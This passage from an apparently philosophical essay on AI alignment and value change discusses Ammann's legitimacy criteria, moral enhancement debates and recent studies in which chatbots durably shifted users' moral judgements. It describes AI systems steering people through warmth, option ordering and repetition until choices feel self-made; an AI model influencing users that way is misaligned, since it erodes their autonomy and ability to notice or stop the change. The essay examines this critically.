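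Under his tentative compromise, the AI should disregard values that somebody has installed through addiction, trauma or lies. Otherwise, it should serve the values of the people alive at the time and use evolved instincts to break ties. If someone has altered the genes behind those values, the new values should count only if people with the new genes could do at least as well as evolved humans in some natural habitat with Stone Age technology. Values that depend on implants wouldn't count.

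The change that reduces war passes this test because Dearnaley expects groups with the edited trait to outcompete the others. Eliminating psychopathy fails because psychopaths would do well again if they reappeared. The AI would therefore have to keep considering what psychopaths would have wanted even after none were left, which Dearnaley calls inconvenient.

The test limits how far values can drift, and a species that can survive without advanced technology is more likely to recover from a disaster. But these benefits don't justify using fitness to judge which changes to people's values are acceptable. An edit that made people more compassionate would fail if others could exploit them, while one that made them more ruthless might pass. Dearnaley needs a rule that people can't rewrite to suit themselves. Fitness provides one, but it doesn't measure whether the resulting people live well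 or treat one another decently.

### Legitimate and illegitimate changes

We could ask how a change in values comes about, instead of fixing the target. In *Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023) first argues that values really do change. People keep meeting situations they have never thought about, and nobody could be born with a hidden opinion on all of them, so they must sometimes form new values. Ammann thinks it tells us very little to say that only shallow values change while a deeper one, such as the wish for pleasure, stays the same, because we can always invent a deeper value to explain a change after the fact.

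She then argues that some changes are legitimate and others aren't. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, which summarises her case, adds that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. So an assistant could wrong Mara by locking in her present weights, even if it didn't change her.

For Ammann, legitimacy depends on the process and not on whether the new values are good. She suggests two related criteria: how far the person directs the change, and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. In her examples, three people come to love jazz. Daniel, much like Callard's music student, goes to concerts until he learns to appreciate the music. Elsa joins a jazz-worshipping cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley watches whatever a recommendation system offers and is obsessed within weeks. Daniel's change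 is legitimate and Elsa's isn't. Finley's is in between, because nobody forced it, but Finley didn't set out to change and the system may have made the change harder to stop.

Ammann presents this as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education. Education is a hard case because children don't choose to go to school and can't leave. If children had to direct each change in their values, most schooling would be illegitimate. The criteria work better if we look at what pupils can do afterwards. Teaching pupils to read widely and argue back makes them more able to revise what they were taught, while punishing doubt makes them less able to. But this means judging schools by how much independence they produce, and parents who care more about tradition may reject that standard.

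Advertising also varies in how easily people can resist it. People can simply walk past a poster for running shoes. They are least able to resist when advertisers work out when they feel loneliest and show them a status symbol at that moment. If Mara's employer had spent years encouraging her wish for rank because ambitious engineers work longer hours, her present weights would have a doubtful history of their own. That would give her a reason to examine them, but it wouldn't entitle anyone else to change them for her.

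Suppose Mara's sister slips the treatment into her coffee. Mara prefers her new life and thanks her sister when she finds out. The change still fails both criteria, since Mara neither started it nor had any chance to stop it. Her thanks don't change this, because the drug produced the preferences behind them. If the drug wore off after three months, she would get her old judgement back and could refuse another dose. That would make the wrong less serious but wouldn't remove it.

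If one dose is permanent, the treatment isn't fully legitimate even with her consent, because she can't change course halfway. One reader of Ammann's essay compares such cases to a rope bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. The reader thinks such a change can be acceptable if the person approves of it now and would still approve if they knew more. Ammann sees the appeal, but doubts we can find out what the better-informed person would approve of. She accepts that her criteria will rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that would instantly make everyone peaceful.

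They will also allow some bad ones, since a person can freely study their way to cruel opinions. So a change in Mara can be legitimate, in that nobody wronged her by making it, and still not improve her.

### Influence that people don't notice

Ammann's criteria are hardest to apply when influence feels like help. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes systems that steer people through warmth, the order in which they present options, and gentle repetition, until a choice feels like the person's own. Over time, people may also stop working out their own reasons and stop consulting anyone who might disagree. *Situating Vulnerability* concludes that surface consent isn't evidence of autonomy, so telling users about the influence isn't enough. If Mara's assistant warned her that it might affect her values and she clicked "agree", her click would show very little about who directed the change.

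*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, includes guidelines for identifying distorted value judgements in real conversations. The guidelines exclude cases of genuine moral learning, in which users reflect on the AI's view, integrate it thoughtfully and feel that it represents their own values. They also exclude cases in which the AI helps people put into words what they already valued. These distinctions are sensible, but users' feeling that the values are their own is an unreliable sign, because users whose values have changed are likely to feel this however the change happened. Signs of reflection during the conversation are better evidence of moral learning.

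Recent experiments suggest that talking to a chatbot can change people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a persuasive chatbot tried to make some people's moral judgements stricter and others' more lenient, while a control group provided a baseline. Participants rated how immoral various acts were and how much punishment they deserved at three points in time, and the shifts were still there after 14 days. The paper suggests that this influence may last longer than ordinary social influence, but testing that would require human persuaders making the same case. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that people's priorities shift temporarily towards a personal focus after they interact with language models.

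Two weeks is much shorter than the years someone like Mara spends building a career, and a person can rate an act as more immoral without wanting anything new. Still, the results weaken any assumption that an assistant can serve someone for years without changing their values.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat AI alignment as the problem of governing how people's preferences develop. They divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. They want a person's values to change coherently, on the basis of sound knowledge, and in ways the person endorses on reflection. They also want to limit manipulation and to give people more power over their lives when the future is uncertain.

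The layers are useful because an assistant needs less justification to suggest salad for lunch than to change what Mara lives for. But small choices can build up into commitments, as Kanwal and Tran point out. A limit on each nudge would therefore need a limit on the total too, or the assistant could gradually give Mara any values at all, as happened to Gandhi with the pills. Someone also has to decide what to do when the requirements conflict. For example, growing up often breaks coherence, and a manipulated person may endorse their new values.

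### Making people morally better

In a 2008 article and their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that we may need to change people's values deliberately. Human moral feelings evolved in small groups with simple tools, so people care most about those close to them and about the near future. Modern technology lets a few people kill millions, and lets billions of people damage the climate unintentionally. Moral education works slowly and incompletely. Persson and Savulescu conclude that we should look for biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In 2008 they added that if safe methods became available, there would be strong reasons to make them compulsory, because the people who most need them are the least likely to volunteer.

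Few people wanted a kindness drug when Riis, Simmons and Goodwin asked them, which gives some support to the last point. But even a compulsory programme would have to be extremely effective to prevent rare catastrophes. If ten million people could make a deadly virus and one in a million of them would release it, a drug that stopped 90% of those ten people would still leave one, which might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The argument is stronger for problems like climate change, where a modest improvement in most people would help.

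John Harris replied in 2011 that moral enhancement of this kind threatens freedom. He borrows Milton's idea that God made people able to stand but free to fall. Harris argues that if a drug makes it impossible for someone to do wrong, there is no virtue in their doing right. He also doubts that a drug could target the right feelings, since an aversion to violence that stops a murderer might also stop someone from defending a victim. He would rather improve people's reasoning and their knowledge of the consequences of their actions.

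Persson and Savulescu answer that being very unlikely to do wrong isn't the same as being unable to. A kind person who would never torture a child has reasons for refusing, and we don't consider her less free than a cruel person who has to struggle against the urge. They go further and imagine a "God Machine" that reads everyone's thoughts and changes a person's mind only when they are about to do something terrible. They accept that the machine would take away the freedom to commit those acts, but think preventing them could be worth the loss.

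They are right that having good motives doesn't make a person unfree, so Harris's argument works better against the machine than against a drug that strengthens sympathy. But it matters how people acquire those motives. If Mara worked for years to become kinder, she directed the change and could have stopped, whereas if a government put a drug in her water, she would have the same motives without having been able to direct or stop the change. Most people accept some compulsion to prevent serious harm, and a small enough loss of control might be justified if the danger were great and nothing milder would work.

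Another risk of a compulsory programme is that if officials used the drug to strengthen the wrong feelings, the citizens they had treated might be less able to notice and less inclined to complain. Ordinary laws don't carry this risk, because people who live under a bad law can still see that it is bad and campaign against it.
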